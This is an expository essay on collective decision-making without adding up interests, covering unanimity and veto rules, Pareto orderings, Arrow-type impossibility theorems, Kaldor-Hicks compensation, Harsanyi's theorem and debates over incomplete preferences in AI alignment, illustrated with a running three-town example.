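# Unanimity, vetoes and agreement on rules as alternatives to adding up people's interests

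## What does it mean to decide without trading people off?

Collective choice means making one decision for several people who want different things. Parliaments, companies, families and international bodies all do this, mostly by aggregation, which means combining people's interests or preferences so that gains to some can outweigh losses to others. An official assessing a new road aggregates by adding up its costs and benefits in money, and an election officer does so by counting votes.

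Opponents of trading people off have long held that a group should act only when nobody loses, only when everybody agrees, or only on principles that it can justify to each person. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) traced this idea from John Locke's theory of government by consent, through the American politician John C. Calhoun and the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, to the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock and the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff. Rae concluded that consensual decision is logically unattainable. That conclusion applies to the most ambitious version, in which nobody ever comes under the authority of others without agreeing to it, and more modest versions need to be assessed separately.

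### Three towns and four options

Suppose three towns must choose one joint project or none. The figures are each town's gains in money compared with doing nothing.

| Option | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (no project) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 8 | −1 | 17 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Anyone who adds up the gains will choose B, whose total is more than double that of A or C. A majority vote also selects B, because Towns 1 and 2 each do best under it and so B beats every other option by two votes to one. Town 3 ends up poorer than if the three towns had never met, although two of the proposed projects would have harmed nobody.

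Adding up gains and losses can give a different result from a majority vote. If Town 3 lost a hundred units from B instead of one, the total would fall to −82 and anyone adding would reject B, but the vote would still go two to one in its favour. Under both methods, though, gains to Towns 1 and 2 can settle what happens to Town 3. According to *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter by Buchanan and Tullock on Econlib, the essence of majority voting is that the minority must "accede to actions which they cannot prevent" and cannot claim compensation for the damage.

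### Why some people object to adding

The objection is easier to see with people in place of towns. *One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020) builds on a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A child has a painful disability, and the treatment requires a move to the city, which will take the child away from friends and the pleasures of the countryside. The parents can decide by asking whether the later benefits exceed the earlier losses. But if the losses fall instead on a second child, who has no disability, comparing the same quantities no longer settles the matter, because one child loses and another benefits. Steuwer thinks the parents may still plausibly move, even if the losses are somewhat larger than the benefits.

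Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. Richard Price raised it in 1758, three decades before Jeremy Bentham's founding work of utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total well-being. In 1971 John Rawls famously wrote, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Robert Nozick added in 1974 that a person used for someone else's benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". A dental patient who suffers today gets the benefit later, but Town 3 gets nothing from B.

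The total itself is also open to doubt. As Steuwer recounts, C. S. Lewis argued in 1940 that two people with equal toothaches do not make a toothache twice as bad, since nobody feels both. Similarly, nobody receives the total of 17 under B. But money, unlike a toothache, can be handed over. If Town 1 paid Town 3 two units, B would leave the towns with gains of 8, 8 and 1, and Town 3 would do better than under Q. Such a payment, from those who gain by a change to those who lose by it, is called compensation. If Town 1 actually pays, the complaint about B disappears, but a payment that it could have made and didn't does not help Town 3.

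Defenders of aggregation have several good replies. In *Reading Nozick* (1981), Nagel held that weighing one person's benefit against another's loss doesn't require the "silly idea of a social entity" to whom both belong, only the common belief that, for example, harm to ten people is worse than similar harm to one. Derek Parfit made the point more sharply against John Taurek, who had denied that we have any duty to save the larger of two groups from equal harm. *Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation* quotes Parfit's answer: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." On this view, adding up people's interests respects them as separate people, since leaving out the tenth person would treat that person as worth nothing.

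Temkin (2009) suggests that talk of separate individuals may have led some philosophers to confuse compensation with moral balancing. In the towns example, Town 3 can be right that nobody has compensated it and still be wrong that B is unjustified. The essay *Separateness of Persons*, which defends utilitarianism, goes further and denies that anyone could reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off that goes against them. It cites Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who observe that anybody who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts imposing a cost on one person for another's benefit. Critics charge that the separateness of persons leads to a "Paretian morality" in which nobody need ever accept even a small sacrifice for others. Steuwer, who supports the idea, accepts that its proponents need a way to avoid that result.

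These replies refute the claim that no one may ever bear a burden for someone else. They do much less to show that the option with the larger total should always be chosen. Brink (2020) takes a similar position in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, arguing that the separateness of persons raises questions about the place of aggregation in distributive justice but does not resolve them.

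A rule can also refuse to add people's interests together and still compare them. Nagel once considered a rule that finds the person with the strongest objection to each result, then picks the result where that objection is weakest. With money as the measure, the worst-placed town gets −1 under B, 0 under Q, and 1 under either A or C, so B drops out and A ties with C. This requires comparing one town's position with another's, but not adding them up. *Separateness of Persons* illustrates a problem with the rule, which, taken literally, would put giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth ahead of averting a pandemic that would leave that person unharmed.

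### The basic terms

The status quo, or default, is what happens if the group adopts no proposal. In the example, it is Q. The status quo may be unfair or harmful, and leaving it in place is a decision with its own consequences. Rae quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom as saying that government inaction is as much a policy choice as action is.

A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving from Q to A or from Q to C is a Pareto improvement. Moving from Q to B is not, because Town 3 would lose one unit. It still would not be one if Town 1 gained a thousand. Neither A nor C is a Pareto improvement on the other, because Towns 1 and 2 would lose from a switch to C and Town 3 would lose from a switch to A.

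An option is Pareto-optimal when no available option is a Pareto improvement on it. *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency* explains that a Pareto improvement is a relation between two states of affairs, while Pareto optimality is an attribute of one. An option can therefore be Pareto-optimal even if moving to it makes someone worse off. B is Pareto-optimal because any move away from it would make Towns 1 and 2 worse off, yet moving from Q to B makes Town 3 worse off. A and C are also Pareto-optimal. Only Q is not, because A and C are both Pareto improvements on it.

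Under a unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if every member accepts it, so each member has a veto, the power to block a proposal. A proposal can also get unanimous support without a unanimity rule. All three towns might vote for A over Q under simple majority rule if nobody had proposed B or C. A group can also give vetoes to only some members, but this protects only those members. If only Town 1 had a veto, B would still pass. A veto for Town 3 also doesn't give each of its residents a veto. Town 1's gain of 4 under A could combine large gains to some households with losses to others, in which case people's interests are still being added up within the town.

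Consensus is a looser notion. Members discuss a proposal until nobody maintains an objection, even if not everyone prefers the result. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, defines consensus formally. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* explains that a decision counts as consensual if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Members that are silent or absent therefore cannot block a decision. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) confirms that this standard still applied in July 2026. Even so, a few members can block many others. In February 2025, Van den Bossche reports, a small group blocked a request from 66 members to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into the WTO's treaty framework.

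Some organisations use "consent" to mean a decision rule under which a proposal passes unless someone gives a reasoned objection that the group's procedure recognises. Suppose Town 3 opposes A only because it prefers C. Its opposition defeats A under a unanimity rule, but not if the group recognises only objections that point to some harm. Refusing a proposal in this way to get a better offer is called holding out, and it is why a proposal can benefit everyone and still fail to win everyone's agreement.

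### Four ways to avoid the trade-off

The most direct way to avoid what B does to Town 3 is to act only on Pareto improvements. This doesn't require anyone's consent, since an administrator who knew the figures could impose A without asking and each town would gain. But Buchanan and Tullock treat agreement as the test. Economists of their school define "better off" by the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, and so, the Econlib chapter argues, only unanimous consent can definitely show that a change is an improvement. This is sensible as a point about evidence, but consent is not foolproof. Town 3 might hold out against A even though it would gain, or accept B out of generosity or because it misread the accounts.

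Vetoes, by contrast, depend on actual consent, or at least on nobody actually objecting. The outcome turns on whether people vote, sign or keep quiet. If Town 3 has a veto and uses it, the proposal fails, whether the town acts from fear of loss or from spite. Actual consent also binds people in a way that no calculation of benefit does. In the older tradition of Hobbes and Locke, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains, a person who consents exercises a power to bind themselves and so takes on an obligation.

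Consent can be actual without being explicit. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) describes tacit consent as a kind of actual consent, in which others take a person's conduct, such as accepting the benefits of an arrangement, as a sign of agreement to it. People can also give actual consent to something hypothetical. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still being repaired has really agreed, even though the trip may never happen.

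People can also seek unanimity on rules instead of on each decision. They agree at the constitutional stage, when they choose the rules for later decisions before they know which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock developed this idea. Towns that expect a long series of projects, and cannot tell which towns will lose from which projects, might all accept majority voting. B could then go through against Town 3's vote, under a rule that Town 3 had agreed to.

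Real populations have seldom agreed unanimously to the rules they live under, so theorists usually appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to. In Stark's formulation, what justifies a rule is that idealised people, choosing under ideal conditions, would have accepted it. The Stanford article calls the modern version "doubly counterfactual" because the agreement is hypothetical and so are the people agreeing, who are better informed or more impartial than the actual citizens.

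In the best-known objection, which Stark quotes, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. Dworkin allowed that the reasons a person would have agreed to a rule may be good reasons for enforcing it, but then those reasons, rather than the hypothetical agreement, would justify enforcement. Lawyers had a similar dispute over economic efficiency. Craswell (1992), in *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings*, recalls Richard Posner's argument that efficient legal rules have two justifications, their efficiency and the fact that rational parties would consent to them. Jules Coleman answered that such consent adds nothing to the appeal to efficiency.

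Stark thinks the objection does not apply to theories of morality in general, because duties such as not harming people never depended on anyone's consent. Many contract theorists also concede that imagined agreement does not bind, and use it only to bring out what reasons people have. That is a fair defence, but it means that anyone who tells Town 3 that a wiser, more impartial Town 3 would have accepted B is offering an argument, not reporting something Town 3 did, and Town 3 can ask for the reasons behind it.

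The remaining approach is to act only on principles that one can justify to each person affected. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave this view, contractualism, its standard form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would rule it out. The article contrasts this test with Rawls's search for principles that everyone would agree to. Scanlon's test doesn't rest on actual or hypothetical consent. Whether people actually accept a principle doesn't settle whether it passes, because they may refuse it without reasonable grounds or accept it when they could reasonably have rejected it.

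Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on how the alternatives would affect other people. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden someone else more, my burden doesn't make it reasonable for me to reject the principle. Individual people's objections are compared one at a time, so several small objections can't be added together to outweigh a large one.

How Town 3 fares under this test depends on the baseline used to measure burdens. If the baseline is the status quo, B costs Town 3 one unit while A costs nobody anything, so Town 3 can reasonably reject a principle that permits B. If the projects are compared directly, Town 1 has the stronger objection, because it is 6 units worse off under A than under B, while Town 3 is only 2 units worse off under B than under A. B also beats C, since Town 1 is 9 units worse off under C than under B, and Town 3 is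 7 units worse off under B than under C. Neither comparison adds up different towns' gains or losses. Money is a crude measure, since a unit may matter far more to a poor town, and Scanlon also allows objections on grounds other than well-being, such as that a principle treats someone with disrespect. Even so, a veto would protect Town 3 from B however much the other towns stood to gain, whereas the contractualist test protects it only when its objection is the stronger one.

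## How many choices can be settled by asking that nobody be made worse off?

A group that acts only on Pareto improvements never has to weigh Town 3's loss against Town 1's gain. But it can compare very few options, and the number shrinks quickly as the group grows.

### The Pareto ordering

The Pareto ordering ranks option x above option y if moving from y to x is a Pareto improvement. It ranks them as equally good only if everyone is indifferent between them. If one person strictly prefers x and another strictly prefers y, the pair is unranked, so the ordering is incomplete. It is still transitive, because if everyone finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then everyone finds x at least as good as z.

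The three towns' four options form six pairs, and the Pareto ordering ranks two of them: A above Q, and C above Q. In the other four pairs, Town 3 prefers Q, A and C to B, and C to A, while Towns 1 and 2 have the opposite preferences. The towns can therefore rule out doing nothing (Q), but the ordering doesn't help them choose among the three projects.

"Unranked" does not mean "equally good". Suppose a cheaper contractor adds half a unit to each town's gain from A, so the improved project, A+, yields (4.5, 3.5, 1.5). Every town prefers A+ to A. If A and C were equally good, A+ would also have to be better than C. But A+ does not rank above C, because Town 3 still gets 6 from C and only 1.5 from A+. Someone adding up the gains would rank A and C equally, at 8 each, and would therefore rank A+ above C.

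Philosophers call this reasoning the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career would not clearly beat the musical one, so the two don't seem equally good either. Some philosophers reply that one career may be better although we don't know which, or that "better" is vague. Neither reply applies to A and C, since the figures are known and the definition is exact. But the towns example establishes less than Raz's was meant to. It shows only that the Pareto ordering doesn't compare A with C, and somebody willing to weigh the towns' interests against each other could still compare them.

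### How quickly agreement disappears

Suppose n people each rank x and y by tossing a fair coin. The chance that they all prefer x is (1/2)^n, and the chance that they all prefer y is the same, so they agree with probability 2^(1−n). Engineers face the same problem when they design for several objectives at once. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) gives the same formula, with n as the number of objectives, for the chance that one of two random designs is at least as good as the other on every objective.

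Coin tosses are a harsh assumption. The last column of the table instead gives each person a 99% chance of preferring x.

| People | All agree, if each tosses a coin | All prefer x, if each does so with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 100 | effectively never | 37% |
| 1,000 | effectively never | 0.004% |

If each of a thousand people independently had a 99% chance of favouring a proposal, they would all agree on about one proposal in 23,000. To have an even chance of unanimity, each person would need about a 99.93% chance of favouring it.

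These figures assume that people's preferences are independent, which they seldom are. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* notes that positive correlation raises the chance of agreement and negative correlation lowers it. If a hundred people all judge a proposal by whether it will keep their water clean, they will mostly accept or reject it together, and the chance of unanimity will be much closer to 99% than to 37%. But if ten people in every thousand live beside a proposed road and object to it, the chance is zero. The calculation is best read as a benchmark for groups whose members have unrelated reasons for their views.

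As agreement becomes rarer, the Pareto ordering also eliminates fewer options. *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (2016) quotes a formula for the expected number of Pareto-optimal options when n people rank m options at random. The formula is m − C(m,2)/2^(n−1) + C(m,3)/3^(n−1) − …, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to pick k of the m options. For three people and four options it gives about 2.9, close to the three in the towns example. For ten people and ten options it gives 9.9, so the group can eliminate only about 0.1 options on average.

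Voting simulations show the same effect. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023) counted how often various voting systems violated a preference shared by every voter. With three voters and six options, plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did so in about 63% of elections. With ten or more voters, every system failed less than 1% of the time, and the rate kept falling as the number of voters grew. A large electorate can easily satisfy a requirement to respect unanimous preferences because its voters hardly ever all prefer the same option in a pair.

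### Calling the unranked options equal

The economist Amartya Sen proposed filling the gaps in the Pareto ordering by treating every pair it leaves unranked as a tie. Under his Pareto extension rule, x is at least as good as y unless moving from x to y would be a Pareto improvement.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, sets out the conditions that only Sen's rule meets. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. Its ranking of x and y must depend only on how people rank x and y (independence of irrelevant alternatives). It must follow the Pareto ordering wherever that ordering puts one option above another, and swapping two people's rankings must not change the result. The collective ranking must be complete, and strict preference must be transitive, though indifference need not be. Weymark also shows that if the collective ranking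 may be incomplete but must be fully transitive, the Pareto ordering is the only rule that meets the conditions.

Indifference is not transitive under Sen's rule. In the towns example, A+ ties with C, and C ties with A, yet A+ is better than A. The ties also don't depend on how much anyone gains or loses, or on how many people are on each side. B would still tie with A if Town 3 lost a hundred units instead of one, and an option that 999 people prefer ties with one that a single person prefers. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about Pareto efficiency in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, which applies the theory of collective choice to AI systems. They note that an outcome may be Pareto-efficient even if it is ideal for one person and terrible for everybody else.

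Weymark adds that if nobody is indifferent between any two options, both rules leave the same options unbeaten. For the towns these are A, B and C. So the Pareto ordering protects Town 3 from B only if we add an instruction never to leave the status quo for an option that doesn't rank above it. Sen's rule weakens the case for that instruction by ranking B and Q as equally good.

### Why weaker demands lead to vetoes

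Sen's rule is one of a long series of attempts to get around a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. As Holliday and Kelley (2021) state it in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, the theorem applies when there are at least three options and a method turns any combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive collective ranking. If the method respects unanimous strict preferences and satisfies independence, then one person is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's. A natural response is to ask for less than a complete and transitive ranking. *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) still takes this approach, adapting Sen's rule to rank individuals by the performance of their teams.

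The philosopher Allan Gibbard found in 1969 that requiring less of the collective ranking doesn't help much. He kept completeness but allowed indifference to be intransitive, as Sen's rule does, and proved that the result must be an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, a group gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can prevent the collective ranking from going against his or her own strict preference. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard calls such a system "vastly unsatisfactory". Weymark dropped completeness instead, kept full transitivity, and also got an oligarchy. When two oligarchs disagree about a pair, Gibbard's conditions produce a tie, while Weymark's leave the pair unranked.

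The proof is short and can be followed with three towns. A group is decisive if its members' shared strict preference always prevails. All three towns together are decisive because the method respects unanimity. Suppose the smallest decisive group is Towns 1 and 2. Let Town 1 rank three options x, w, y from best to worst, let Town 2 rank them y, x, w, and let Town 3 put w on top.

Towns 1 and 2 both prefer x to w, so x ranks above w collectively. If y also ranked above x, then by transitivity y would rank above w, although only Town 2 prefers y to w. A lemma in Weymark's paper shows that a group able to prevail over everyone else on one pair can prevail on every pair, so Town 2 would be decisive by itself. But the smallest decisive group has two members, so y cannot rank above x. Town 1, which prefers x to y, has therefore blocked y from ranking above x. By independence, the same holds whenever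 the towns rank x and y this way, wherever they place w.

If the method must also treat people alike, the oligarchy has to include everybody, so everybody gets a veto. Weymark describes a trade-off in which spreading authority more widely leaves more pairs of options unranked. *Classification aggregation* (2026) extends Gibbard's result to methods that meet its conditions most of the time, but not always, although its bound on how closely such methods must resemble an oligarchy is very weak.

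A still weaker requirement is that the collective ranking contain no cycles, so that x never beats y while y beats z and z beats x. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that this isn't enough either. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) summarises their theorem, which adds a condition called positive responsiveness. This roughly means that a tie breaks in favour of an option when someone comes to like it more. Together with independence and respect for unanimity, the condition guarantees that at least one person is a "vetoer", whose strict preference for x over y always prevents y from ranking above x.

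The vetoes come from the need to prevent cycles. Suppose Town 1 ranks three options x, y, z, Town 2 ranks them y, z, x, and Town 3 ranks them z, x, y. If no town can block the other two, x beats y over Town 2's opposition, y beats z over Town 3's, and z beats x over Town 1's. To prevent this cycle, some town must be able to block one of these steps. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) describes a general version by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb, for rules that satisfy independence, treat the options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. If there are five options and we divide the voters into five equal groups, at least one group has a veto, and if the rule also treats voters alike, every group of that size has a veto. With at least as many options as voters, some individual has a veto. The three towns have four options, so under any such rule that also treats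 the towns alike, each town has a veto. Blair and Pollak proved in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (1982) that even without those extra conditions, when there are more options than people, someone can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions.

All these theorems rely on independence, and rules that relax it can avoid vetoes. Holliday and Kelley argue that the lead x needs over y may reasonably depend on the rest of the election, such as whether the majorities form a cycle. They think a rule that gives everybody a veto may suit some small committees but is impractical where conflict is inevitable. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* defends one alternative, Split Cycle, which has no vetoers. But Split Cycle compares the sizes of majorities, so a larger group can again prevail over a smaller one. Welfare economists more often escape Arrow's theorem by comparing how much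 different people gain and lose. Either solution gives up what made the Pareto ordering attractive to opponents of trade-offs.

### Changing the options instead

The Pareto ordering ranks few pairs among a fixed set of options. But a group that won't weigh its members' interests against each other can still look for better proposals, because payments and lotteries create new options, and some of these rank above the old ones.

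| Option | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| B, with Towns 1 and 2 each paying Town 3 one unit | 9 | 7 | 1 | 17 |
| B, with Town 1 paying Town 3 four units and Town 2 paying three | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| An even chance of B or C (expected gains) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

If Towns 1 and 2 each pay Town 3 one unit, B becomes (9, 7, 1). No town does worse than under A, and two do much better. B with these payments is also a Pareto improvement on Q, but not on C, because Town 3 would gain 6 from C. If Town 3 instead receives seven units in all, the result is (6, 5, 6), which is a Pareto improvement on Q, A and C.

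The towns still disagree about the size of the payment. Any extra unit for Town 3 comes from the other two, so the Pareto ordering doesn't rank the versions of B against each other, and a town with a veto may hold out for a larger share. Compensation also requires something transferable that the losers accept as making up for their loss. Money could plausibly do this for a rise in taxes, but much less plausibly for the flooding of a burial ground. Someone has to estimate the losses, which the losers have reason to exaggerate, and the gains have to be large enough to cover them. If Town 3 lost a hundred units under B, the other towns' combined gain of 18 would be far too small.

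A lottery can help when payment is impossible. With an even chance of B or C, Town 1 expects a gain of 5.5, halfway between 10 and 1, and the other towns expect 4.5 and 2.5, each more than the town would gain from A. Any probability of B between 1/3 and 5/7 also gives all three towns better prospects than A. With many options, an algorithm can search for lotteries of this kind. Town 3 accepts a risk of losing one unit for a chance of gaining six, and it decides for itself whether the possible gain is worth the risk.

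But expected gains matter only to people willing to take risks. A poor town might reasonably prefer a certain gain of 1 to a gamble that could leave it with a loss. The towns must also bind themselves before the draw, because if the result is B, Town 3 will be worse off than under Q and will want to withdraw. And they must agree on the odds, which is easy with a public coin toss but harder when the uncertainty concerns the weather or the economy. Towns 1 and 3 might accept a gamble because of conflicting beliefs, with Town 1 thinking B is likely and Town 3 thinking C is.

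*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) sets out a related result. When people maximise expected utility by their own probabilities, a collective ranking can respect all their unanimous preferences and give everyone positive weight only if they all use the same probabilities. The paper relaxes this requirement for people who are unsure of the probabilities and consider a range of them. Their ranges can differ, as long as at least one set of probabilities is plausible to everyone.

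### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists were uncomfortable with how little they could recommend if they were limited to Pareto improvements. Even free trade fails the test, because it hurts some producers. According to the economics blog Interfluidity's *Welfare economics*, John Hicks warned that such caution could lead to "the euthanasia of our science". In 1939 he and Nicholas Kaldor proposed a weaker test, under which a change is desirable if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should actually be compensated was a political question rather than one for economists.

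By this test B is better than Q. Towns 1 and 2 gain 18 units between them and Town 3 loses one, so they could compensate Town 3 and have plenty left, though they may never do so. When gains and losses are all in money, asking whether the gainers could compensate the losers is the same as asking whether the total has risen. The Kaldor-Hicks test is therefore a form of aggregation, and it gives the same ranking as adding up the gains, with B first, A and C tied for second, and Q last.

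When there is more than one good, the test can also give contradictory results, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* discusses an example from Coleman, in which two people each prefer one apple and one loaf, say, to two of either. Suppose the first person has two apples and the second has one loaf. A project turns one of the apples into a loaf and gives it to the second person, who now has two. She could give him one loaf, which would leave her where she started and leave him with an apple and a loaf, which he prefers to two apples. The project therefore passes the test, but so does reversing it. Once he had his two apples back, he could give her one and be no worse off than under the project, while she would have an apple and a loaf, which she prefers to two loaves.

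Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* defends the ordinary test for practical use because investments in infrastructure typically let a society produce at least as much of everything, without trading one good for another as Coleman's project does. This answers the charge of inconsistency for many real projects, but the losers still get nothing. The New Palgrave entry accepts that an applied economist who uses the test must "weigh together Eve's losses and Adam's gains".

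## Can an agent act sensibly on unanimous preference alone?

The Pareto ordering leaves most pairs of options unranked, but anyone who has to act will end up with some option. A natural response is to look for a complete ranking that respects unanimous preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under standard assumptions about risk, every such ranking adds people's interests together.

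### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns an agent (whoever or whatever makes the choice) and the people the choice affects. All of them maximise expected utility, which means they give each outcome a number and prefer the gamble with the highest average, weighted by probability. They also agree on the probabilities. As *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) restates the theorem, if the agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody else is, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi added conditions that make every weight positive.

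If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, everybody is indifferent between them, so the agent is too. How the agent values a gamble therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. The agent also maximises expected utility, so it must value a 50-50 chance of two lists at the average of their values, and likewise for other odds. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice, has this property.

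Suppose the three towns' gains are utilities, Towns 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, and Town 3's weight varies. At equal weights the agent picks B. It switches to C once Town 3's weight passes about 2.3. It doesn't pick A at any positive weights, because an even chance of B or C gives all three towns higher expected gains than A does. A heavy weight gives Town 3 only limited protection. At a weight of 10, a gain of 11 units for Town 1 still outweighs a loss of one unit for Town 3.

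The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If we double Town 3's utility numbers and halve its weight, the agent's choices stay the same, so choosing the weights requires some further view about how to compare one town's gains with another's.

Utilitarians can accept all of Harsanyi's premises. Someone who thinks it better to toss a coin for a scarce medicine than simply to hand it to one of two equally sick patients will deny that the agent should maximise expected utility, because the toss doesn't increase it. Opponents of trade-offs will more naturally deny that the agent needs a complete ranking. Bradley (2015) holds in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality doesn't require one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) agree in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and also deny that an AI system serving many people should maximise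 their aggregate preferences. By contrast, Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility, including completeness, in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He argues that people who violate an axiom can end up worse off by their own standards.

### What to do at a gap

An agent can rank options consistently even if it can't compare every pair. Instead of one utility function it has several, and it ranks x above y only when x scores higher on all of them. Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without the completeness axiom in 1962. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that, given a suitable continuity condition, any ranking of gambles that satisfies the other axioms has this form. The Pareto ordering is an example, with one function for each person. Truman Bewley developed a parallel theory in which the agent has one utility function but several probability distributions,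 and prefers a change only if it raises expected utility under all of them.

These theories describe the gaps, but an agent also needs a rule for acting when it meets one. Suppose it holds C and accepts any swap that the towns don't unanimously oppose. It accepts B in exchange for C because Towns 1 and 2 gain, then accepts Q in exchange for B because Town 3 gains. The towns have gone from (1, 1, 6) to (0, 0, 0), so every town is worse off. A trader could now sell C back to them for half a unit each and start again. Gustafsson's arguments rely on this kind of sequence, called a money pump.

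Bewley's answer was inertia, which means the agent keeps what it has unless every one of its probability distributions favours a change. The equivalent for the towns is to move only on unanimous approval. An agent that does this never swaps C for B, so the pump can't start. But where it ends up depends on its starting point and the order of offers. If it starts at Q, it accepts whichever of A and C is offered first and then refuses the other. If it starts at B, it refuses A, C and Q, and Town 3 keeps its loss.

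Inertia also wastes opportunities. A+, the improved version of A, gives each town an extra half unit. Suppose the agent holds A and can get A+ only by first swapping A for C. The agent refuses that swap because Towns 1 and 2 would lose from it, so the towns stay at A, although all three prefer A+.

### Committees with vetoes

AI alignment researchers have debated whether this behaviour is a defect, because they want to know whether capable AI systems will inevitably act as if they had a single utility function. Wentworth (2019) argued in *Why Subagents?* that they need not. He imagined a committee that chooses a pizza and must agree unanimously to any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee keeps whichever topping it has, and nobody can exploit it, yet no single utility function describes its choices.

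Wentworth argued that when the number of options is finite, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The committee can sometimes be smaller than the group it represents. For example, Towns 1 and 2 rank the four projects identically, so a committee of Towns 1 and 3 would have the same gaps as all three. In Wentworth's main example, financial markets, traders never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth, so a market's later choices depend on who has become rich by then.

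Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that the members of such a committee would do better by giving up some of their vetoes. They also used pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which each gives up that veto with some probability. Suppose this shifts a tenth of all cases from mushroom to anchovy and another tenth from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is then as common as before, and pepperoni has replaced some of the mushroom. If each step in a person's ranking is worth 1, John loses 0.1 from the first shift and gains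 0.2 from the second, while David gains 0.2 and loses 0.1, so both come out 0.1 ahead.

Wentworth and Lorell concluded that members with vetoes have an incentive to keep contracting until the committee acts like a single utility maximiser. Unanimous preference itself therefore pushes the group to fill the gaps in its preferences, which makes trade-offs hard to avoid. John and David both want a contract under which each will sometimes lose. They still have to bargain over which contract to sign, and they need compatible expectations about the offers they will get. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that if the two expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, although they might find bets or insurance that do.

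### Remembering what one turned down

Elliott Thornley thinks a better decision rule makes the contract unnecessary. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley proposed that an agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it likes strictly less. An agent that swaps C for B has turned down C, so it will refuse Q, which every town likes less than C, and the money pump stops after one step. Thornley showed that the rule never forces an agent to act against its own preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

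Petersen (2023) formalized a similar idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps, and never follows a plan if another available plan is strictly better. It therefore avoids the waste caused by inertia as well. If it holds A, it can see that swapping A for C and then C for A+ is better for every town than keeping A. Petersen proved that the agent avoids such losses even when it is uncertain what will happen, provided it can assign probabilities.

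Petersen studied whether an agent that doesn't know what choices lie ahead gradually fills in the gaps in its preferences as it makes more choices. Petersen found that the gaps stay as they were if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how many gaps close. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely moves the filling-in to the start, when the agent picks a plan.

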